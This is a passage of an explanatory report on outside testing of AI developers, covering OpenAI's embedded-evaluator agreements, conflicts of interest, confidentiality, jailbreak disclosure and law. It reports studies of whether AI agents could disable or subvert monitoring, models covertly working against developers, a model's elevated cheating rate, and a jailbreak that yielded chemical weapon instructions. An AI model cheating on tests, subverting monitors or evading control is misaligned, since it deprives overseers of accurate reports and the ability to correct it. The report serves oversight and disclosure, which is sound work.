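| Public exercises | Organisers, sponsors and volunteers | A short session with each model | Mainly the organisers | Usually nobody |
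| Unsolicited research | The researchers or their funders | The released product | The researchers, at their own legal risk | The researchers, by trying the attack again |
| Embedded evaluators | No settled practice | Internal code, records and selected staff | The evaluators, subject to the developer's redactions | No settled practice |

The last column matters because a developer can easily think it has fixed a flaw when it hasn't. All three of the office assistant's fixes stopped the reported attack, but two still let variants through. An outside tester whose contract ended with the report can't try those variants. The company could pay the tester to return after the repair and let them keep some variants private until then.

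Testers also need enough time. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before release but received four, and had to reduce the scope of its work, according to a disclosure that NPR describes. The disclosure follows AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

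### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research tried out a deeper form of access at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. The researchers mainly wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity the system covered and to find out whether agents could disable or subvert it (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation, along with the monitor's prompts and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

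According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a private 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently disclose what had been redacted, though they expect more transparency in future.

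The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood did not verify the fixes.

The summary appeared on 22 October but covers the system only up to 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the visit, and the researchers didn't assess those changes. So the pilot shows that two outsiders with internal access could find weaknesses in three weeks, but it provides little evidence about how well the monitoring worked when the summary appeared.

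### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length.

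| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
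| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run; a broader test of monitoring still depends on agreement about its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after training | About six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended for early 2027 |

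Most of this work concerns how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice misbehaviour. None of it mainly tests whether a customer can jailbreak a released model, so the agreements don't replace the other forms of red-teaming.

Six people are assigned to Apollo Research's part for four months, which comes to about 100 person-weeks, compared with six for the summer pilot by METR and Redwood. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert their controls, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have done so during internal use, and whether their reasoning for it would be detectable.

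Apollo also negotiated the right to publicly explain the limits of its work. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. METR and Redwood had no comparable right in the summer.

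Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo might be able to establish this from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but without independent evidence it can't disclose that the monitor was off.

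### Whether this is employee-like access

Critics responded that OpenAI had promised more. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with staff on an approved list. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

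That rule could discourage the conversations evaluators most need, because an employee who thinks a safeguard is broken may not want the company to know who pointed it out. Von Arx argues that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, and evaluators can't request a record they don't know exists.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that, in many cases, OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessment teams. It contrasts the agreements with METR's October proposal, which said that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.)

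OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. One of its managers described the access as deep and said it covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The assessors can use training checkpoints and internal monitoring records, which gives them far more access than an ordinary contractor gets but less than an employee has. thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

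### Conflicts of interest

An evaluator that wants to work with a company again has a reason not to embarrass it. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favourable results, but the company still decides whom to invite next time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

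Evaluators that refuse payment can still have conflicts of interest. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work on unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products encourage "a cordial relationship". It shares an office building with staff from some AI companies, and some people on the project the disclosure covered had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict of interest policy intended to balance such ties against the skills a project requires.

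An evaluator's other business with a developer can be larger than the evaluation. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for its embedded evaluations in September 2026, although Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He also thinks Goodfire's part of the programme looks much like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience.

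It would be hard to exclude everyone with a connection. One estimate in NPR's report puts the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, points out that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, also says few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

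Disclosure helps readers decide how much weight to give a report, but it doesn't make the evaluator less dependent on the developer. A different payment system could reduce that dependence. If several developers paid into a shared fund and a third party assigned the evaluators, no developer could reward a lenient evaluator with more work. Evaluators would still need the developer's cooperation during the evaluation.

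### Confidentiality and the fear of leaks

Developers have good reasons to restrict what visitors can take away. An evaluator with access to training code could pass valuable methods to a competitor, deliberately or by taking a job there. CNA reports that AI companies worry about this, and that worry explains the escorts and company devices in the summer pilot. A detailed account of a weakness could also help attackers exploit it before the company fixes it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published.

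The contracts can restrict testers much more than these reasons require. In excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, testers had to get written approval before publishing their work. The outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself were confidential. A tester bound by all of these clauses couldn't tell readers about the restrictions without permission. A looser excerpt let researchers publish non-commercial work based on the public version of a model, which helps only if the problem is still present in that version.

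When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post (METR, 2026). Both sides informally understood that the review was meant to catch confidential material, not to vet safety conclusions, and METR made no changes that it considered problematic. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also defended the arrangement, arguing that developers share more technical detail when they know it will stay confidential.

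Companies can also penalise their own staff for sharing too much. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. thezvi writes that the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. He doesn't settle whether the dismissals were justified, but he expects them to discourage others from speaking to evaluators. All three former employees said that the November terms made it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

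A company can protect secrets without controlling the evaluator's conclusions. It can let the evaluator publicly state what it couldn't examine and how much of the report the company removed. Apollo's terms partly provide for this. The company can also give an unredacted copy to a government body, which can check whether the redactions were reasonable.

### Reporting a jailbreak without an invitation

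In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that people who find a jailbreak on their own often have nowhere safe to report it. Both find and report jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so they have direct experience and a stake in the outcome.

As of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company graded their findings against a rubric they couldn't see. Anthropic's confidentiality terms covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. A researcher who found that the same attack worked on another company's model might not be free to warn that company.

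Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either had no programme for reporting security flaws or excluded jailbreaks from it. Google argues that disclosure programmes are unsuitable for jailbreaks, which need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. When they tried Google's in-product reporting, they had no way to describe a jailbreak method and got no confirmation that anyone had received the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

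Researchers also take a legal risk. Trying to get forbidden output from a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use, even if the researcher only wants to report the problem. The developer could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. Many software companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who follow stated rules, but it may not cover jailbreaks if the company's security programme excludes them.

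Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that AI developers make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect researchers from losing their accounts. The technical safe harbour is harder to provide because a company that suspends accounts after repeated blocked requests can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker, who could also claim to be doing research. Registering researchers in advance would help, but the company would then decide who may test its product.

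Companies have legal worries too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks, because the record could later help people sue it for negligence. The same worry could keep a company from acknowledging a report, since it would then have less to explain in court, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show that this caused any particular silence. Litigation is a real prospect. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

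Anthropic's programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 has more open terms. Anthropic set it up after the US government caused access to the model to be suspended over fears about its cyber abilities. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The programme doesn't pay for findings.

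Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports of a wide range of harms year-round, publish their grading rubrics and share jailbreak data with one another. The non-disclosure agreement they propose would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret. It would let researchers inform governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

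Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse as a longer-term step. It would receive reports, grade them consistently and notify every affected developer at once. It would also hold back publication for a limited time, pay researchers from a fund that developers finance, and publish statistics on how long each fix took. They base the idea on CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the tool as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to take part.

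Publishing a fixed jailbreak can be riskier than publishing a patched software flaw. A software company can usually remove a specific flaw, and publishing the details afterwards does limited harm to users who have updated. But a filter that blocks one jailbreak may miss a variation on it, so the general description of a "fixed" attack could still help an attacker. A clearinghouse would also hold many working attacks, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. These risks are reasons to publish less detail and guard the collection well, but they don't justify keeping even the existence of a resolved jailbreak secret indefinitely.

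### When testing is for show

Feffer and colleagues' criticism that red-teaming can become "security theater" also applies to outside testing. A company can gain credibility from a well-known evaluator's name even if the evaluator had only a few days and a narrow question. METR and Redwood's staff spent six days on site when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Disclosing this limitation makes the report more useful, but a press release that mentions only an independent investigation would leave it out.

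A company's control over publication can also weaken the evidence. Suppose an assessment finds a serious flaw in 80% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If the company must publish the result, a clean report cuts the odds that the system is weak by a factor of 4.5 (0.9/0.2). If the company instead commissions three independent assessments and publishes only a clean one, a weak system has a 49% chance of getting at least one clean report, and a strong system almost always gets one. A published clean report then cuts the odds by a factor of only about 2.

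Companies can reduce this doubt by announcing each assessment before it begins, including its scope and when the report is due. OpenAI did part of this in November by naming the four organisations in advance, so readers will know to ask why if one of Apollo's two reports never appears.

In two exercises, outside evaluators published unwelcome findings even though OpenAI had a say over what the public could read. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. The summer pilot exposed vulnerabilities that OpenAI then had to patch.

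### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models using up-to-date methods, and run and document adversarial tests to find and reduce the risks. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine these providers a year later.

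The article doesn't require outside testers. According to NPR, the Act recommends third-party evaluation but doesn't require it. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice make a stronger commitment to use independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when they can't find a qualified one.

NPR also reported that no law mandated third-party evaluations, which is hard to reconcile with Illinois SB 315, a state law on frontier AI signed in July 2026. But laws in this area can require different things. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its published safety plan might never attack any of its controls. If the plan requires only weak tests, the company can pass the audit and still have weak controls.

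California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report their misconduct. Such a registry could help companies find auditors and make it harder for bad ones to keep working, but it would not by itself require developers to hire an auditor.

Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. According to ITPro, OpenAI presented its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord. thezvi finds that plausible but notes that the accord commits the companies to much less than the employee-like access Altman had pledged.

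Kokotajlo argues that the law should require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Without that specification, a company could comply by giving an evaluator four business days.
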